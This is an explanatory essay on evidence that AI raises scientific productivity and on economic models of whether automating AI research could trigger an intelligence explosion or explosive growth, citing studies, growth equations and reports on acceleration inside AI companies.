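Individual successes don't show whether scientists in general have become more productive. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, is the largest attempt to find out. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics, according to Physics World.

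Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 60% more citations per paper. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that they also became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, as work moved towards the areas richest in data.

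AI explains at most part of the threefold difference in scientists' output, because scientists with large teams and plenty of money are more likely to try AI and would have published more anyway. Most of the study period also came before chatbots, so the figures largely describe older kinds of machine learning. The narrowing of research topics matters more for the pace of progress. If AI draws researchers to the same few questions, more of them duplicate one another's work, which lowers λ in the ideas production function.

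Studies of chatbots find smaller gains. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints and estimated that researchers who adopted AI raised their output by 36% to 60%, depending on the preprint collection. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) estimated gains of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024 for adopters in the social and behavioural sciences.

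*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a serious objection to the first of these estimates. The study behind that estimate dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper that a detector flagged. Suppose the detector flags 10% of papers by chance. An author who writes one paper in a year has a 10% chance of being flagged, but an author who writes five has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once. First flags will therefore tend to fall in busy years, and output will seem to jump when the author "adopts" AI. When critics ran simulations and placebo tests in which AI had no effect, they found increases of similar size. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link against this objection. AI may well raise output, but this dating method can't establish by how much.

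*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others in the same field and year to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, but only 5 points more likely to introduce new terms. This fits the idea that AI is good at recombining existing knowledge. It is also compatible with a narrowing of topics, since scientists can combine ideas in new ways to study the same few subjects. Here too, scientists who were already more adventurous may have been the first to use AI.

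### The paper MIT disowned

Randomly giving AI to some researchers and not others would avoid most of these problems. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to have found a company that had done almost exactly this. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly timed waves. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that new product prototypes rose by 17%. It also reported that the best scientists gained far more than the rest.

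The paper attracted wide press coverage and praise from leading economists. Then a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned it, and two of those economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, took the concerns to MIT. In May 2025 the university said it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy.

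The results had been easy to believe partly because they covered every step from discovery to patent to product and gave a precise and plausible effect size for each. But no outsider could examine the company's data, and careful statistics can't make up for unsound data. Anyone can rerun the check of the Riemann proof, whereas readers of a study of one unnamed company mostly have to trust its author. The effect of AI on research inside companies is therefore much less certain than it appeared in 2024.

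### Papers, discoveries, technology and knowledge

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure research productivity and notes that they don't rise and fall together. Four outcomes matter most for the speed of technological progress: papers, discoveries, results that people can use, and growth in knowledge. Scientists can write more papers without discovering more, and they can discover more without producing anything that people can use. Growth in knowledge speeds up only if the rate of discovery stays high.

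| Field | More papers | More discoveries | More usable technology | Faster growth of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Yes | Yes, hundreds since September 2026 | Not yet | Yes for a few months, too early to know if it will last |
| Theoretical physics | Yes, about 30% more | Some, but few people have checked the new papers | No evidence | Unclear |
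| Chip design | No good data | Little evidence | Some layouts in use, benefit disputed | Unclear |
| Materials and automated laboratories | AI users publish more | Many predictions, few confirmed | Little evidence | Unclear |
| Biology and drugs | AI users publish more | Promising leads and candidates | Some candidates in trials | Unclear |

Mathematics is the only field in which the data clearly show a surge of discoveries, and that surge could be temporary. AI may be working through a backlog of problems that existing ideas could have solved if enough skilled people had tried. Witten's remark about Balaban suggests this, as does Keating's comment to Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis uses many things that people had already toyed with. If a model can solve 9% of a list of open problems, running it on the same list again will add much less.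 Progress will then slow unless the models improve or mathematicians find new ideas to build on.

Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof itself uses completely different ingredients, but nobody, including Alpöge, understands it well enough yet to be sure. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians have since signed it. The 3SUM result is an encouraging counterexample. Two specialists simplified Claude's algorithm and explained it to others, and within six weeks another group had found a different method and used it to solve problems that the first had left open.

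## When AI research speeds up AI research

When AI finds a better way to train AI systems, the next system can be better at the same kind of research, whereas proving a theorem doesn't make an AI better at proving theorems. This loop is behind Good's intelligence explosion, and it is the narrow process to compare with society-wide acceleration. Its speed depends on how much each round improves the AI and how long each round takes.

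### Three loops with different delays

AI is software that runs on chips made in factories, and AI could help improve all three. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, treats each as a separate feedback loop. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories produce faster chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

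| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less to refine an existing one | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

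Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The last two columns are rough guesses, and the chances leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 100,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses to learn. It then guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that software could go on to become ten million times as efficient as the brain.

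AI will probably automate the software loop first. The work is done entirely on computers, and AI companies know their own workflows and can collect as much data on them as they need. Chip research is harder to learn because specialists pass on much of their skill in person, and many experiments have to be done physically. Chip production comes last because it requires capable robots.

The software loop starts first, but Forethought thinks it is the least likely to keep accelerating by itself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a burst of software progress fades after about a thousandfold improvement, and the chip loops take over later, slowly at first. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops together.

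### Why r has to exceed 1

In chips, r has been about 5 for decades, yet chip progress has not exploded. Faster chips didn't create more chip engineers, so companies had to hire more. But once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort grows along with the technology.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the condition with numbers. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output is added to the input. The input then grows by 1%. When input reaches 400, output has to be 40 to keep growth at 1%. If output is 80 instead, growth rises to 2%, and if output reaches 320 when input is 800, growth rises to 4%. Output doubles twice each time input doubles, so r is 2.

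In the ideas production function, research effort L becomes proportional to the level of technology A, which gives:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Here c is a constant. The growth rate of A is c · A^(λ−β), which rises as the technology improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is below 1, full automation still gives progress a boost, but the boost fades.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out what those values would imply. Averaging the three estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises its growth rate by 31%,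 so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If AI research sped up AI research, the next nine doublings would take 17 months, compared with about 40 at a steady pace. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

The 17 months are counted from when AI takes over all the research, on the assumption that nothing else gets in the way. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in research effort that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models.

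The estimates of r are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values well below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, when duplicated work should make the gain smaller. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23.

The data also come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly. Some gains that look like better software may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, which would make those estimates too low.

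The hardest question is how much computing power the experiments need. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that more efficient software lets each experiment use less of it, so the same chips could run more experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu point out that this would fail if a useful experiment had to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, and that run always used as many chips as the company could spare. Better software would make both more powerful, but the experiment would still need as many chips as before. Based on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in that case.

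Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Eth and Davidson consider values of r from 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for the limit on experiments, which is why Forethought gives the software loop only about even odds.

### Ord on generation time

The equation for A assumes that every improvement starts to help immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much the equation's predictions depend on that assumption. A becomes infinite at a definite date whenever the exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above 1. The exponent is above 1 exactly when r is, but it is a different quantity. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 and r is 2.

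Ord models growth as a series of separate rounds instead of a smooth process. Each round has its own length, called its generation time. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can be enormous by then but not infinite. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the gains from those rounds must add up without limit.

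Generation time can approach zero but shrink too slowly to produce a singularity, however much each generation improves on the last. For example, if successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how doubling times could shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... approaches 4, so the computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

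Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds go as before and end after 3.75 years, with computers 16 times as fast as at the start. Every later doubling takes three months, so the computers are 32 times as fast after four years, 512 times after five and 8,192 times after six. The result is steady exponential growth instead of a singularity, although sixteenfold growth each year is still extraordinary. With a minimum of one year per round, speed would only double each year.

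Generation time also matters for the forecast of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months. The ninth doubling in that calculation takes about 15 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. That pace is possible only if training gets much shorter, if each new model brings several doublings at once, or if most of the gains come from refining existing models.

Ord thinks generation time will probably reach a minimum. A round of improvement can take seconds if AI changes only the software around a model, and decades if it has to invent a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines. The quick rounds improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. Growth might then accelerate while AI takes over slow human work, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit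 a decade of progress into each year.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

People still do part of AI research, so the present loop is weaker than one that AI runs alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated the present loop's strength in September. They found that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

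The threshold follows from two estimates. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that doubling effort doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must raise effort by roughly 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is probably too high as an average for the period, because the researchers' estimate is likely to be inflated and research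 also needs computing power. But the gain per point has been rising, so the latest models may add more than the average.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that estimate is used and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each doubling of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes.

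### Evidence from inside the companies

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also tests every new model on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

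Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic picked only moments when the human choice was poor, and another copy of Claude did the judging.

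These results don't show how much faster AI as a whole is improving. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a February risk report.

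Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the speed-up in progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

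METR later got much better access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause this, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

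Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a lot of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. The evidence also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

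Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled, the gain would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model was less than five points better than its predecessor. But self-reported productivity is a poor measure of research effort, for the same reasons that made the 9% figure too high.

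A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the loop has become self-sustaining, because AI assistance could raise the pace once without continuing to raise it. Other causes can also speed up progress. The best scores on the capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and came well before AI did much AI research. METR compares the past year mostly with the period after that change, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

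According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI says that it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and that agents able to run code help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance deep learning by March 2028. Neither statement measures how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result of its use of AI.

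### Narrow skill and broad skill

An AI can pass benchmarks without being useful across an economy. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled applies to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making AI software efficient while improving much more slowly at running a hospital or managing a construction site.

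This could happen because AI learns fastest where a computer can quickly check the result. Checking whether new code trains a model faster takes hours at most, but finding out whether a business plan was good may take years. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid gains at first in software, mathematics and similar fields, with slow progress in messier ones. The recent results in mathematics are consistent with this.

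Narrow progress can also stall, just as slow steps limit a research project. If AI lowers the cost of only one of two expensive steps in training a model, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the other step. Some techniques have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

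But a spurt of progress in AI research could spread to other fields. An AI that is good only at optimising software might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. Its successors could then learn skills for which data are scarce, including many that the rest of the economy depends on.

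## How faster research in one field speeds up others

Progress in one field often provides something another field needs, which economists call a spillover. In an example from Chan and colleagues, better computer chips run better chip-design tools, and engineers use those tools to make better chips. That loop alone hasn't caused explosive progress in chips. Progress in a loop between fields speeds up only if the fields gain enough from each other to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

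The economic historian Joel Mokyr traced modern growth to a loop of this kind between knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tests his idea on historical texts by comparing how innovative each title was with how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. Before the eighteenth century, titles that drew more on the other kind were no more innovative than the rest, or even less so. By the middle of that century, they were more innovative. This correlation doesn't prove that the loop caused modern growth, but it suggests that two fields can exchange knowledge for a long time before the exchange leads to more innovation.

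### Two fields that improve each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when a network of such fields accelerates. The simplest network has two fields, software and chips, each with a fixed number of researchers:

growth rate of software = c₁ · chips^p / software^β₁

growth rate of chips = c₂ · software^q / chips^β₂

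The constants c₁ and c₂ set the overall pace. As before, each β measures how fast a field's own ideas get harder to find. The exponent p measures the strength of the spillover from chips to software research, and q measures the spillover in the other direction.

Suppose both βs are 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.6. If software doubles in quality while chips stay the same, software's growth rate falls by 29%. The same happens to chips if they double alone. But if both double, the better chips raise software's reduced growth rate by 52%, leaving it 7% higher than before either doubled. Chips' growth rate also ends up 7% higher, so the next doubling takes less time in both fields. With spillovers of 0.4 instead, both growth rates would fall by 7% after each joint doubling.

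In general, the pair accelerates if p · q is larger than β₁ · β₂, so one spillover can be weak if the other is strong. With both βs still at 0.5, spillovers of 1.5 and 0.2 are enough, because their product is 0.3 and the product of the βs is 0.25. But if chips help software and software doesn't help chips, p · q is zero. Chip progress then slows down, and eventually software progress does too.

For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues use a table that records how strongly progress in each technology responds to the level of every other. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates by itself if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This number summarises the effect of applying the whole table repeatedly, so a strong link in one place can offset a weak one elsewhere.

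### Researchers that multiply with output

Each field in this example has a fixed number of researchers, but for most of history the number of people grew with output, because more food could support more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which makes the growth superexponential. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more researchers.

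AI could restore the feedback loop between research and economic output. If machines do part of the research, an economy that produces more can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them. Better software and chips also let it run more AI researchers for the same money.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already put the basic idea into an equation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their own paper, describes it as a machine whose capability grows at a rate that depends on its current capability. As in the software loop, the outcome depends on whether returns are increasing or decreasing. The network model treats software research, chip research and ordinary work separately, so it can show which of them matters most to automate, which a single equation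 can't.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when it is superexponential. With their estimates for today's economy, growth becomes explosive if:

1 · f(software) + 5 · f(chips) + 0.53 · f(general research) + 1 · f(production) > 1

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of that sector's tasks that AI does, from 0 to 1. General research means research that raises TFP in the rest of the economy. Production means making goods and providing services.

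The four numbers come from working out how much further AI labour a 1% rise in the economy's AI labour eventually creates. AI labour here is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software they run.

- **Software research.** If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f%. The model uses returns to research, r, of 1 for software, so software efficiency eventually rises by f%, and AI labour rises with it.
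- **Chip research.** The same reasoning applies, but r is 5, so AI labour rises by 5f%.
- **General research.** Here r is only 0.32, so TFP rises by 0.32f%. Higher output then pays for more buildings and equipment, which raise output again. If labour earns about 60% of income and capital 40%, these rounds add up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ..., or about 1.67. Output therefore rises by about 0.53f%, and spending on chips rises in proportion.
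- **Production.** Labour accounts for 60% of production and AI does a fraction f of its tasks, so output first rises by 0.6f%. The same rounds of investment multiply this by 1.67, which makes f%.

The condition adds up these four effects because each sector forms its own loop by adding to the AI labour that all four sectors use. In the two-field example, the spillovers were multiplied because each was one link in the same loop. If the original 1% increase creates more than another 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth keeps accelerating.

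This calculation counts the work of the battery chemist from the opening example only through its economic effect. A better battery raises output, and some of the extra output pays for chips. The condition leaves out direct knowledge spillovers, such as a theorem that leads to a faster algorithm or a material that makes a better chip. If those spillovers are large, less automation would be enough.

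Davidson and colleagues also simulated how long the economy would take to reach a singularity. The table combines their results with the sums from the condition.

| What AI automates | Sum | Time to a singularity in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0.53 | Growth isn't explosive |
| All software research, nothing else | 1 | Exactly on the threshold |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 1 | Exactly on the threshold |
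| About 13% of tasks in every sector | 1 | Exactly on the threshold |
| 15% of tasks in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% of tasks in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | About 6 years |

Chip research reaches the threshold in the table when AI does 20% of it, while software research reaches it only when AI does all of it. Growth therefore becomes explosive if AI goes on to do 21% of chip research, but there is no software research left to automate. A software intelligence explosion needs either a higher r than the model assumes or some automation in the rest of the economy. A little is enough in this model, since 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33 to the sum, mostly from chips.

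Trammell and Korinek reached a compatible conclusion in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They found that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

Growth changes most as the economy nears the threshold for explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that another five percentage points would make growth explosive. This is because each increase in AI labour leads to another. If each increase is half as large as the one before, the total is twice the original increase, but if each is 90% as large, the total is ten times the original.

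The column also states that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. But under the condition above, it contributes five times as much as automating a production task and about ten times as much as automating a general research task.

The economic part of the loop can also work inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's revenue can take the place of national output, because a firm that earns more from better AI can buy more chips and data. They consider this effect "self-evidently already occurring". An AI company could therefore speed up well before national growth figures changed.

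### What the six years depend on

A higher sum doesn't always mean a faster explosion. Automating 20% of tasks everywhere gives a sum of 1.51 and takes nine years, while automating all software research and 5% of the rest gives 1.33 and takes six years. This is probably because software already improves much faster than other technologies, so a loop that runs mainly through software completes each cycle faster.

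Close to the threshold for explosive growth, the explosion can be very slow. Davidson and colleagues write that output in the model may take many decades to become infinite. During that time, the economy could look much like one without explosive growth.

The simulations also assume that AI takes over a certain share of tasks at the start and that this share then stays the same. The initial jump makes simulated progress too fast, since companies would need years to put AI to work on even 5% of all tasks. But keeping the share fixed afterwards makes it too slow, because AI that had become thousands of times more plentiful would surely take over more tasks. It isn't clear which error is larger, since both depend on how quickly AI spreads through the economy.

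Davidson and colleagues admit that the investment rates in their simulations are unrealistic, but this affects the dates more than the threshold. An economy that spends 2% of its output on chips and one that spends 10% both double their spending when output doubles, and the threshold depends only on that proportional growth. The economy that spends less takes longer. But at present, spending on AI chips is growing much faster than output. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is possible only because companies are spending a rising share of their money on it. That share can't rise forever, and once it levels off, the stock of chips can grow only as fast as output and chip-making technology allow.

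The pace also depends on whether many AI researchers can work productively at the same time. The threshold depends only on r, but for the same r, a lower λ gives a slower acceleration. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, limits on running research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research and development.

The paper presents the six-year figure as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its Appendix C also gives slower results. The model's equations leave out generation time, although six years allows only a few rounds of new chips. The simulation is better as evidence that a modest amount of automation outside software can matter a great deal than as a forecast of timing.

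### How much rests on the estimate for chips

Chip research supplies 5 of the 7.53 points that full automation of every sector would give, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on the r of 5 for chips. Halving that r to 2.5 would raise the threshold to 20% of tasks in every sector. If r for chips were 1, the same as for software, the threshold would be 28%. If chips stopped improving altogether, it would be 40%.

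The size of atoms and the time needed to build factories are reasons to expect a lower figure in future. The estimate also describes transistor density, which is only a stand-in for how much AI work a dollar's worth of chips can do, the quantity that matters in the loop. That quantity can improve through better chip layouts and memory even when transistors stop shrinking, and it can fail to improve if denser chips cost much more to make.

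The threshold depends little on the estimate for general research. Ekerdt and Wu's argument about researchers' ability would raise the coefficient for general research from 0.53 to about 0.98, but this would lower the threshold by less than one percentage point.

The six-year case depends mainly on software. If AI does 5% of the work elsewhere, software's r has to be above 0.67 for growth to become explosive. The central estimates described earlier, between 1.2 and 1.9, are well above that. But Eth and Davidson also considered 0.5 reasonable, which would bring the sum to only 0.83. Growth could still become explosive if AI did about 8% of the work elsewhere instead of 5%, so software's r alone doesn't determine whether it does.

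Forethought's odds for the three loops in AI research also suggest that chips are more promising than software. But they don't independently support the network model, because Forethought based its piece on then-unpublished mathematics by Halperin and Houlden, two of the model's four creators.

The model may also understate what AI could do. Ord observes that its measure of AI progress is efficiency, meaning how many AI workers a given amount of computing can run. The AI researchers in the model become more numerous but never more intelligent, so he calls the result a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. Since real AI companies can pursue both kinds of progress, Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound on what AI research can achieve. Slow factories and physical limits could still hold back progress in the wider economy.

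### What an automation share measures

Even a 13% share can have a large effect in the model, because the model makes strong assumptions about the tasks that AI takes over. If AI does 20% of the tasks in a field, a millionfold increase in AI labour multiplies the field's research effort by about 16 in the model. By contrast, under Amdahl's law, a project in which AI does 20% of the work instantly runs only 1.25 times as fast.

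The gap comes from the Cobb–Douglas formula the model uses to combine tasks. Under this formula, abundant work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others, so tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and find that explosive growth remains possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The automation share is hard to observe where it matters most, although their column describes it as observable. Counting tasks isn't enough, because some tasks contribute far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, offer a better method based on spending. If a company chooses its inputs to minimize costs, the elasticity of its research output with respect to any input equals that input's share of spending. For example, if a chip designer spends $80 million on engineers and $20 million on AI that does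 engineering work, the automation share of that work is about 20%.

A very cheap AI might do half of a company's research tasks and still account for only 1% of its spending. In that case, 1% is the right figure to use, because the company would already be spending more on AI if doing so would get much more research done. But this reasoning holds only if the company judges the value of AI correctly, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

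AI companies haven't published the figures required for this method. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of the companies' research spending goes to running AI for research. They found only related estimates. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest going to final training runs. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coders grew 100-fold in six months, but it gave no starting point, so the share could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

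The best available substitute is the estimate that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August with only high-level human supervision. If the automation share for all software research were also 26%, it would contribute 0.26 to the sum, and AI would have to do about 11% of the work in every other sector to reach the threshold. But the estimate covers only one leading company, and it measures completed work instead of spending.

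Figures for the wider economy measure the model's inputs even less directly. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. If each of them had handed 5% of their tasks to AI, it would be doing 1% of all respondents' work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The automation share in production is therefore probably still small. Neither source gives a figure for chip research, where each percentage point of automation has five times as much effect.

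## Growth from automating labour and building more machines

An economy could also speed up without any new ideas if machines could do the work that people do now. In the network model, AI that did all production work but no research would bring the sum to exactly 1. The economy would then grow at a constant rate, which could be many times higher than today's.

### Why labour sets the pace today

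If a workshop with ten machines and ten workers buys ten more machines, its output doesn't double, because nobody is free to run them. The same applies to a country. If labour earns 60% of income and capital 40%, doubling all the machines and buildings raises output by only about 32%. Doubling the workforce as well would double output, but a workforce takes decades to double. Labour is probably the only key input that an economy can't readily increase in step with its output, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*.

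If robots and AI can do workers' jobs, an economy can expand its own labour supply by using part of its output to build more machines, which then produce more output. Copying a factory requires no new invention, so this loop doesn't slow down as ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software.

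### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

The heads of several AI companies expect AI to benefit the world mainly through research. In the 2025 Epoch AI essay that sorted medical scientists' tasks, Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would instead come from automating ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett started from the causes of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of that came from giving workers more capital to work with. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points. They credit research, split about equally between private and public, with half of the TFP contribution, which is 0.4 points or about 20% of productivity growth.

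They estimate that increasing all labour by 10% raises output by about 6%, while increasing research by 10% raises it by only a fifth as much. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, a 10% increase in research would raise output by about 3%, half the effect of labour.

The 20% figure leaves out an indirect effect. Better technology makes new machines worth buying, and this kind of accounting credits those machines to capital. In the network model, such reinvestment multiplies the effects of research and extra labour by the same factor, 1.67, so the effect of extra labour remains larger.

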